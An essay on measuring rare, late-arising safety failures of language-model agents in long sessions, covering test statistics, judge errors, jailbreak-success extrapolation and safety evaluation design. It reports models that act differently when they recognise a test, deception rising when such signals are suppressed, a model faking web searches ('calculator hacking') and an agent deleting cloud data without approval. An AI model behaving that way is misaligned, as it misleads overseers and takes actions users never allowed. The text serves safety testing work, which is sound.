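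Publicity also favors long conversations. Suppose that every reply in every conversation has the same 1% chance of encouraging a false belief, and that a case becomes public only after five such replies. A 200-turn conversation has about a 5% chance of reaching five, while a ten-turn conversation has about one chance in 40 million. Journalists and researchers would then collect almost only long conversations, even though the risk per reply was the same in short ones.

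## Estimating failures that are rare and come late

If a developer carefully tests long sessions and sees no failures, the result is good news, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, especially for the last turns of the longest sessions.

### What a clean test can show

If a share p of all sessions would fail, the chance that n independent sessions all end without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

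If 300 sessions of 200 turns each contain no failures, the upper bound on the share of 200-turn sessions that fail is 1%. A model that truly fails in 0.5% of sessions would produce no failures in such a test 22% of the time. If the hazard is constant and the same in every session, the test amounts to 60,000 turns without a failure, which gives an upper bound on the hazard of 0.00005 per turn.

The per-turn bound depends on the hazard being constant. The last 50 turns of the 300 sessions contain only 15,000 replies, which gives a bound of 0.0002, four times weaker. The last turn has 300 replies, which gives a bound of 1%. The test therefore can't rule out a model that never fails in the first 199 turns and then fails 1% of the time at turn 200.

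The bounds are even weaker if sessions end early, as most real ones do. In the next example, 300 sessions again contain no failures, but only 30 reach turn 200.

| Turns | Sessions running | Bound on the hazard per turn | Bound on the chance of failing in these turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 300 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| 51–100 | 150 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| 101–150 | 60 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 151–200 | 30 | 0.002 | 10% |

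Pooling all 27,000 replies and assuming a constant hazard would give an upper bound of about 2% on the risk of failure in a 200-turn session. Without that assumption, the bound is about 10%, because only 30 sessions covered the final stretch. A Kaplan–Meier curve does not show this uncertainty. With no failures, it stays flat at 100%, and Greenwood's formula gives a margin of error of zero.

The rule of three also assumes that the sessions are independent draws from the kind of use the developer cares about. If the 300 sessions are ten runs each of 30 scenarios, they provide much less evidence about scenarios outside the test. Even if the 30 scenarios were drawn at random from real use, there would be a 21% chance that they all missed a type of request that makes up 5% of that use and always causes a failure.

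Stricter targets require many more sessions. To bound the risk at one session in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 sessions without a failure, or six million replies at 200 turns each. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would need more than 47,000 sessions.

Butler and Finelli (1993) described this limit for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, arguing that testing cannot confirm the failure rates such systems require. By the rule of three, confirming a target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also criticized the common shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separately written backup programs as if the programs failed independently. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the rate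 at which a monitor misses failures makes the same assumption.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, if we have no strong prior view of a program's failure rate, a program that has run for a while without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. By the same reasoning, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, 300 clean sessions would give a 50% chance that the next 300 are also clean, and a 9% chance that the next 3,000 are.

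### When the judge makes more errors than the model

All of these bounds assume a perfect judge. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 18% of 200-turn sessions with no misbehavior. In the test of 300 full-length sessions, it would raise about 60 false alarms.

The developer can't subtract 60 from the total, because the number of false alarms would typically vary by about eight from one test to the next, while a true hazard of 0.00005 would add only three real failures. People can check 60 flagged replies by hand, but failures that the judge missed are harder to find among the other 59,940. If the judge misses half of all failures and each failing session contains only one failure, a clean test bounds the session risk at 2% instead of 1%.

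*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) shows how quickly false alarms build up in practice. The researchers tested detectors of hostile messages on multi-turn conversations and flagged a conversation if any of its messages triggered the detector. One detector flagged every harmless conversation. Their own detector wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it scored each user message separately, and 22% when it could also see the user's earlier messages. When it could see the earlier messages, it missed 4% of the harmful conversations.

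*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) studied how well judges agree when a model is under attack. A language model trained to play a hostile user attacked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models then judged every reply on a scale from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a score of 4 or more.

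In the conference version, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues report agreement among three judges over 112 rounds. Claude and GPT-5.2 gave identical scores 60% of the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 52%, and Claude and Gemini 41%. Given how often the judges used each score overall, two judges scoring at random would have agreed about 38% of the time.

These figures understate how well the judges identified successful attacks, the task that matters most here. Most disagreements were over whether a refusal was flat or polite, and all three judges agreed on all four successful attacks. The published score distributions imply that the judges gave 15 scores of 4 or 5, 12 of them for the successful attacks. The other three must each be a lone high score in a round that the panel counted as safe.

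If the panel was right, a single judge raised a false alarm on about 0.9% of safe replies (three of 324 scores, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.7%). At that rate, one judge would flag 84% of clean 200-turn sessions. Requiring two of the three judges to agree would reduce this to about 5% if their errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because an ambiguous reply is likely to confuse all three judges. The two versions of the paper differ on whether the judges saw the earlier conversation or only the latest reply, which could affect their scores.

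ADVERSA also shows why late turns may contribute less evidence than their number suggests. In trial runs of 30 turns, the attacking model drifted from its goal after about 15 turns, adopted the other model's friendly tone and began thanking it for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the attacker's training on single-turn examples and limited the main experiment to ten rounds. If a simulated user in the 300-session test had stopped attacking after turn 15, only 4,500 of the 60,000 replies would have been under attack. The upper bound on the hazard under attack would then be 0.0007 per turn, about 13 times the 0.00005 calculated from all 60,000 replies.

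### Lower bounds on the time to failure

Several recent methods are meant to get more information from a limited test than counting failures does. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) send the same prompt repeatedly and call the number of replies up to and including the first unsafe one T. The goal is to predict a lower bound L for each new prompt, so that T is at least L for, say, 90% of prompts.

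They first train a statistical model to predict T from the prompt. The predictions may be poor because many prompts never produce an unsafe reply within the budget. They then check the predictions on a separate set of prompts and adjust them until the estimated share of prompts that fail too early is at most 10%. This is called conformal calibration.

Suppose the model predicts that 90% of prompts will last at least 50 replies. Checking this on 200 prompts would take up to 10,000 replies, but the developer has a budget of only 2,500. The developer therefore picks 50 of the prompts at random and runs each for up to 50 replies. Each prompt had a one-in-four chance of selection, so each failure counts as four. If eight prompts fail before reply 50, the estimated miss rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%. This is above the 10% that the model predicted, so the bound of 50 is too high. If only five of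 the 50 prompts fail within the first 30 replies, the estimate for a bound of 30 is 10%, and the developer can use that bound.

In general, if C_i is the number of replies the test allows for prompt i, the estimate is:

miss rate = (1/n) × Σ w_i × [T_i < L_i ≤ C_i]

The term in brackets is 1 if the test ran long enough to check the bound and the prompt failed before reaching it, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is one divided by the probability that the test runs long enough. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so Davidov and colleagues spread the budget over prompts in a way that keeps the weights small.

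The method doesn't assume that successive replies are independent, so in principle T could count the turns of a conversation. It also works with any language model, however poor the initial predictions are. But new prompts must come from the same source as the test prompts, and the developer must decide how long to run each prompt without looking at the replies. Davidov and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on repeated replies by Llama 3.2 to prompts from a public collection for studying toxic text, but not on conversations.

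The guarantee is also loose. In the paper's informal theorem, the true coverage can fall short of the target by as much as:

√((2γ² + 5) / n × ln(1/δ))

Here γ is the largest weight, n is the number of calibration prompts and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 prompts, all run up to their bounds, and δ at 5%, the shortfall can be up to 14 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only about 76% coverage. Actual coverage may well be much closer to the target, but the guarantee is of little use for rare failures, because keeping the shortfall to 0.1 percentage points would take about 21 million prompts. The method is best suited to failures that are fairly common but come at an unknown time.

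### Deciding during the test which runs to continue

Fixing the length of each conversation in advance seems wasteful, because after 20 turns some conversations look much closer to failure than others, and a tester would like to use more of the budget on those.

A tester can continue risky-looking conversations more often without biasing the estimate by choosing which to continue at random, with known probabilities. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations look shaky after turn 20 and 900 look calm. The tester continues all the shaky ones to turn 50, but only a random one in nine of the calm ones. If 20 shaky conversations and one calm one then fail, the calm failure counts as nine, and the estimate is 29 failures per 1,000 conversations, or 2.9%. The unweighted share, 21 of 200, would be 10.5%. This method uses at most 6,000 extra replies, compared with up to 30,000 for continuing every conversation.

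The savings make the estimate for the calm group less precise. It rests on one failure in 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. Rare failures in conversations that look safe are therefore still hard to measure, and they may be the failures that worry a developer most.

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) introduced DAPRO, which brings dynamic budget allocation to multi-turn tests. A successor, PROBE, handles tasks that arrive one after another. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses PROBE to predict an upper bound on how many steps an agent will need to complete each task. In its experiments, PROBE runs the agent up to that bound with a probability chosen to fit the budget, and otherwise does not run it.

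PROBE then adjusts its later bounds based on whether the task finished in time. In the simplest version of this approach, with a 90% target, a miss moves the setting nine times as far as a success, so the adjustments cancel out when one task in ten misses its bound. For tasks it doesn't run, PROBE substitutes an estimated miss probability, and it corrects for this on the tasks it does run. Poor estimates make the results noisier but don't bias them.

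Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on three kinds of multi-step tasks: software fixes, medical document searches and following instructions. Its coverage was close to the 90% target, while uncalibrated predictions fell short of it and a simpler correction produced longer bounds than necessary. The experiments measured time to success, not time to misbehavior.

The researchers suggest using the same framework for unsafe behavior, but warn that its guarantees do not fully certify safety. The coverage guarantee holds on average over the whole stream of tasks, so the bounds could be wrong every time for one unusual kind of task. It also assumes that the judge is right. Safety failures are harder still to bound because the adjustment relies on misses. If only one session in 10,000 fails, a system with a 90% target will have almost no failures to learn from.

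### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that never occur in a test. A model's reply to the same query varies, so a query that produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. At deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

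Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how such maximums grow with the number of observations. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If the tail of the distribution behaves as expected, the highest score among n queries rises linearly with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

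For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4, and the straight line implies that it moves another third of the remaining way with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly have found no failures.

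Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 test queries were accurate to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

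Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Because the method uses only ten scores, one unusual query in the test can greatly change the forecast.

The researchers used a fixed answer because they could compute its probability directly from a model's weights. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

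They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among n queries, using the product from the survival formula for sessions, but taken over queries instead of turns.

All of these experiments used single queries, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000 or tested queries from a different source. A developer could apply the method to sessions by treating each scenario as a query and estimating the chance that a 200-turn session there contains a failure. The shortcut of computing the probability of one fixed answer would not work, because a conversation can go wrong in many ways. Estimating these chances by running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would take 20 million replies.

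### Making rare failures common

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. It reduces the number of samples needed by testing a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

They make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful replies more likely. The method then samples replies from this version and gives each harmful one a weight:

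weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average of these weights over all samples, counting safe replies as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version fails half the time. If the harmful replies have an average weight of 0.0002, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or 0.0001. A researcher who instead sampled 500 replies from the original model would see no failures 95% of the time.

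For safe models, an unsafe version pushed strongly toward harm produces many harmful replies, but they may be unlike the original model's, so a few large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues search for settings that keep the two versions close, for example by using the unsafe version only for the beginning of a reply and the original for the rest. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

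The paper also shows that testing a single reply per request can miss many failures. The researchers sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Judge errors could account for some of this rise. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 50,000 would flag about 18% of requests, enough to explain all of Olmo's figure. If the judge was equally reliable on all five models, its false alarm rate can't have been higher than that, so false alarms could explain at most 18 points of Llama's rise to 74.0%.

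False alarms distort importance sampling estimates even more. In the example above, the unsafe version refuses half the time and the original refuses almost always, so an ordinary refusal has a weight of about two. If the judge mistakes just one refusal out of 500 samples for a harmful reply, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, 40 times the true rate.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request without trying to disguise it could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. They wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests and used risk estimates for 30% of the versions to predict the worst cases among the rest accurately. But they split the versions at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new subjects.

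The paper gives an untested formula for conversations. A simulated user would write the messages, and the weight of a whole conversation would be the product of the weights at each turn. If the weights at each turn cut the effective number of samples by a factor of 1.5, which is modest, ten turns cut it by a factor of 58 and 50 turns by a factor of about 640 million. Using the unsafe version of the model at only one or two turns would avoid most of this loss, but the tester would have to know which turns to choose. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models.

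### Predicting the effect of more attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting how often an attacker will succeed after many independent attempts at the same request. SABER assumes that each request has its own constant chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

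This is the same kind of mixture as the example in which a tenth of sessions were vulnerable, but with a smooth spread of risks instead of two groups. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is one of the two parameters of the Beta distribution. The researchers estimate α from n attempts per request and extrapolate from the success rate at n:

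success after N attempts = 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80% will have succeeded after 1,000. Assuming the same chance for every request would give 99.99%. Using each request's observed success rate would instead give too low an estimate, because it assumes that any request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

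Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, its predictions of the success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the method based on observed rates. The choice of judge made a larger difference than SABER's error: for the same attack and model, the success rates measured with the two judges after 1,000 attempts differed by about four points on average, and by almost ten in one case.

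More attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the letters of a request worked less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt but more often by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the attack model on 75%, as scored by one of the judges.

The Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many others rarely or never did, which a single Beta distribution could not represent. The paper therefore added to the model a group of requests that never succeed. This makes the long-run predictions very different, because SABER's success rate always approaches 100%, while the modified version's levels off below 100%. One attack had succeeded on only 3% of requests after 100 attempts, and data like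 these can't show whether the other 97% would never succeed or are just very unlikely to.

SABER's attempts are separate from each other, unlike turns in a conversation. Its formula would also describe sessions that each have a different constant hazard, but it can't represent a hazard that depends on what happened earlier in the session.

### If the risk jumps after the last tested turn

Suppose a model is safe for 200 turns and then has a 5% chance of failing on each turn after that, perhaps because its software has begun to discard the earliest messages. About 40% of sessions would fail by turn 210. If the tester stopped at turn 200, each method would go wrong in a different way.

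| Method | What it extrapolates to | Data in the published tests | Result if risk jumps at turn 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Nothing beyond the test | Any sessions | A valid bound for 200 turns only |
| Conformal lower bound | New prompts from the same source | Repeated replies to single prompts | A bound of at most 200 turns, which is correct but gives no warning |
| PROBE | Tasks that arrive later | Multi-step agent tasks, scored for success | Bounds change only after runs reach turn 201 and fail |
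| Extreme-value forecast | More queries | Single queries | A forecast for many more sessions of 200 turns |
| Importance sampling | Failures too rare to see | Single replies | Accurate rates for the turns tested |
| SABER | More attempts | Independent repeated attempts | A smooth curve that misses the jump |

Most of these methods extrapolate to more sessions or rarer failures, and none was designed to predict what happens at later turns. The conformal bound is the safest for this purpose because it can't exceed the number of turns the tester has observed. SABER's formula is the most misleading because it gives a number for any length. For example, if 10% of sessions fail by turn 50 and α is 0.05, the formula predicts that 16% will fail by turn 200. If the hazard jumps to 2% per turn after turn 100, about 88% will fail by turn 200.

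A late jump in risk can still take relatively few replies to find if it affects many sessions. Suppose 10% of sessions fail between turns 201 and 400. A tester who continued 30 of the 300 clean sessions to turn 400 would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would need 6,000 replies on top of the original 60,000. A failure that is both late and rare takes many more replies to find, because the tester needs thousands of sessions that all run past the turn where the failures start.

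## Designing a test for long sessions

None of these estimation methods can predict a jump in risk that occurs only in sessions longer than any tested. A developer therefore has to decide how many turns or steps to cover and find a way to run sessions that long within its budget.

### How long to run

The compute needed for a run grows faster than its number of steps. If the model processes the whole history at every step, a 500-step run processes about 25 times as much text as a 100-step run, even though it has only five times as many steps. Summaries and caching (reusing earlier computation) reduce the extra processing, but late steps usually still take the most compute.

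Published session lengths give a starting point. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 steps, so 500 steps is more than 12 times as long. But Anthropic counted only interactive sessions, not automated runs, which are a substantial share of use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls. The longest turns are also changing quickly. According to Anthropic, the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined.

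METR's time horizons suggest much longer tasks, although they are in hours of human work, not of the agent's running time. According to Anthropic, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and estimated its 50% horizon at nearly five hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research were still becoming harder to measure. The shorter estimates are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated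 METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores and found that, at 80% success, they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own internal work.

METR doesn't treat 1,000 one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because separate agents could solve them. But if a single agent works through all the problems, a safety test should count them as one long session, because its history builds up.

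The simplest way to decide how many steps a test should cover is to limit how long real sessions can run. If the software ends every session at step 500, the developer doesn't have to forecast how long users will let the agent run. This works only if the next session starts clean, because a bad rule in the agent's saved notes would carry over.

Some steps give a model more opportunity to do harm than others. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions that customers' software took using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 500-step run would contain about four irreversible actions. A test should therefore log each opportunity for harm and report failures per opportunity as well as per run.

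### Who plays the user

A scripted user sends the same messages to every model, which is cheap and makes comparisons fair. But as the conversation gets longer, the next scripted message is less likely to fit the model's last reply. A simulated user can adapt, but the tester has to pay for a second model and check that it stays in its role. The attacker in ADVERSA stopped keeping to its role after about 15 turns. Human testers can find failures that programs miss, but at a minute per turn, 300 sessions of 200 turns would take 1,000 hours.

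Much of an agent user's job is to approve actions, answer questions and interrupt. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If nobody answers such questions, the run ends early or the agent has to guess. If the developer can run only one kind of simulated user, one that answers questions and approves everything is the more cautious choice, because it gives the agent the most opportunities to fail.

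### Whether to stop at the first failure

Ending a session at the first failure saves money and is enough to calculate hazards and cumulative failure. Letting the session continue also shows whether the model recovers, repeats the failure or does something worse. If testers mark the first failure and let the session continue, they can calculate both the hazard and the failure rate at each turn from the same data.

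The share of acceptable replies doesn't show how many conversations contained a failure. For tests of long conversations about mental health, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the percentage of all replies that comply with policy. This is better than judging only the last reply, as OpenAI's standard tests do, but it still has this limitation, as does the 95% reliability figure that OpenAI published in 2025.

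### The same decision, early and late

Agents can fail more often in long runs simply because long tasks are harder. To measure the effect of length itself, a researcher can put the same decision early in one version of a task and late in another. For example, an agent might find at step 20 in one version, and at step 420 in the other, that the approval for sharing a file has expired.

A tester needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with the same probability takes about 2,300 runs of each.

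Repeating the same few scenarios is a poor way to reach these numbers. If misbehavior is as consistent across repeated runs as success is in METR's data, each repeat adds little information, and the tester should spend the budget on new scenarios.

### Starting in the middle

A tester can sample late steps with less computation by saving sessions partway through and continuing each one several times. Suppose an agent runs to step 400 in 100 sessions, and the tester saves each session with its files and continues it ten times to step 500. This gives 1,000 samples of the last 100 steps using 140,000 steps in total, which is 28% of the 500,000 needed for 1,000 complete runs. The share of text processed is higher, at 42%, because late steps process more text than early ones.

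The weakness is that the 1,000 continuations share only 100 histories. If trouble starts in 1% of histories, perhaps after a bad summary, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains it. The developer would then see no misbehavior in any of the 1,000 continuations and miss the problem.

Reusing another model's transcripts takes even less compute, but the tested model might never have produced that history. A careful model may look worse when it continues a reckless model's work, and a reckless model may look better after a careful start. Multiplying the survival rates of separate segments to estimate the rate for the whole session is also valid only if each segment starts from the tested model's own surviving sessions.

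### Replaying real traffic

Williams and colleagues take a random sample of turns from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after the user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model labels the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers use the share that misbehave to predict the rate after the new model's release. After the release, they grade real traffic in the same way and compare the result with the prediction.

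Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. However, replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product.

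They also measured how much error comes from having a model continue another model's conversations, by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. They estimate that if the replay software had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring for replays between similar models, but it is weak evidence about an agent's 400th step, because the figures average over all ChatGPT conversations and most of those are short.

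Replay is also limited for long sessions because a random sample contains few late turns. If one reply in 1,000 comes at turn 100 or later, a sample of 100,000 replies contains only about 100 of them. If 1% of such late replies are failures, the sample would contain none of those failures 37% of the time. Developers can fix this by sampling late turns more heavily and weighting the results to compensate.

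The second limit, which is harder to remove, is that the new model writes only one reply and never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. Replay, like DelusionEval, therefore can't give a hazard or a cumulative probability. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting averages over all traffic.

OpenAI applied the method to agents before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It resumed its staff's coding runs from fixed points partway through, while a second model with access to the code from that time simulated the results of tool calls. A monitor then scored the final turn for severity. GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw a similar-sized increase when it monitored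 the model's real internal use, which is good evidence that replay can compare two agents. Some of the histories came from a nearly final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduces the problem of borrowed history.

Outside researchers don't have these logs. Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That accuracy is still useful for chatbots, but it is unclear whether a public collection could substitute for agents' traffic.

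### Automated auditors

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Another model scores the finished transcript. Researchers can describe hundreds of situations in a few sentences each and let the auditor develop them, so Petri is well suited to finding kinds of failure that nobody has written a test for.

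An auditor that simulates the tested model's environment is less suited to measuring how risk rises with length. Auditors are commonly limited to about 30 turns, which covers only the start of most long tasks. Raising the limit to several hundred would require the auditor to keep a made-up world consistent through hundreds of tool results. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else, so the final transcript may leave out attempts that the tested model resisted. Researchers should count those attempts too, as with other attacks that allow retries. The failure rate also depends on which situations the researchers described, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

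An auditor can get around the turn limit by starting from a saved session. Running it for thirty turns from step 400 would explore late behavior and cost far less than a full audit, but it would have the same problems with shared or borrowed history.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test, and monitors checked the original model's reasoning for two kinds of remarks, those about being tested and those about how its work would be graded.

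| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The first column shows how recognizable the tests are, not how often the model noticed by itself. The other two columns come closer to measuring that, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Safety Is Moving to Runtime*, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of its main behavioral tests of Claude Mythos Preview, although the model's reasoning had not mentioned being tested. The post also reports that deception increased when researchers suppressed such signals in Claude Opus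 4.7. This account is secondhand, but if it is right, clean results on recognizable tests overstate safety.

None of these figures separates short runs from long ones, and length could make a test either easier or harder to recognize. In the tests that Williams and colleagues studied, the copy relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, which are there from the start. In a more realistic test, each simulated tool result could contain a mistake that gives the test away. If 0.5% of results did, about 92% of 500-step runs would contain at least one such mistake. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the year-long Vending-Bench, but it also recalled the original paper, so length may not have been the reason. But if the software discards or summarizes early messages, a clue in them could disappear.

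Better simulation should help. Williams and colleagues showed a model a real and a simulated ending to the same coding run and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% when the simulator had the code, past tool results and the original run. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 42%. These comparisons cover only the final turn, and small errors could add up over hundreds of simulated steps. A tester could check for this by cutting off test runs and real runs at steps 100, 200 and so on, and asking a model to tell them apart at each length.

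### A plan for a 500-step agent

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that handles office tasks in sessions capped at 500 steps, and wants evidence that fewer than 1% of full-length sessions contain a serious rule violation. Suppose also that a quarter of test runs finish their task before the cap.

| Part of the test | Runs | Steps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs, one per scenario | 450, of which about 338 reach step 500 | 197,000 | Cumulative failure |
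| Added decision at step 20 | 350 | 14,000 | Failure rate early in a run |
| Same decision at step 420 | 350 | 14,000 | Failure rate late in a run |
| Same decision at step 420, conversation cleared | 350 | 14,000 | Effect of the conversation history |

The scenarios should be a random sample of the work that users will give the agent. A simulated user should answer the agent's questions and approve its actions. The software saves each run every 100 steps from step 20 to step 420, so that testers can later investigate where a problem began. If a failure occurs, the tester marks it and lets the run continue.

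The added decisions happen in copies of the saved runs, so they don't affect the main estimate. Each copy lasts 40 steps. All three versions use the same scenarios, the roughly 350 still running at step 420, because tasks that finish early are probably easier. With 350 pairs, the test has about an 84% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 11%. In the last version, the agent keeps its files and standing instructions but gets a short handover note in place of the conversation. If clearing the conversation brings the failure rate back down, the accumulated text probably caused the rise. If it doesn't, the state of the work may be making the decision harder.

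The judge has to work on transcripts as long as the real ones. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that evidence of harm in long runs can be sparse, delayed, or visible only when several steps are combined. On a long-context benchmark, one existing detector's score fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew, while their own detector's score fell from 79% to 76%.

To validate the judge, the company could copy 100 transcripts and plant one violation in each, at early, middle and late steps. Some violations would be detectable only by reading two distant steps together. If the judge finds 95, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is about 90%. This estimate may be too high, because planted violations are probably easier to spot than natural ones. People then review every run that the judge flags. Gaps in the logs would hide failures from any judge, and Qi and colleagues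 include log completeness among the measures a developer should consider before release.

Suppose nobody finds a failure in the complete runs. By the rule of three, 338 full-length runs give an upper bound of about 0.9%, and allowing for a judge that misses one failure in ten raises it to just under 1%. Since this combines two 95% limits, the company can claim at least 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of 500-step sessions contain a detectable violation, on similar tasks with cooperative users. At 10,000 full-length sessions a month, there could still be up to 100 failures. The result doesn't cover sessions longer than 500 steps, hostile users or later versions of the software.

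A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the company should decide beforehand how it would respond. If it changes the agent and reruns the test until no session fails, the bound no longer holds. An agent that fails in 1% of sessions has about a 5% chance of passing this test once, but if the changes make no difference, it has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

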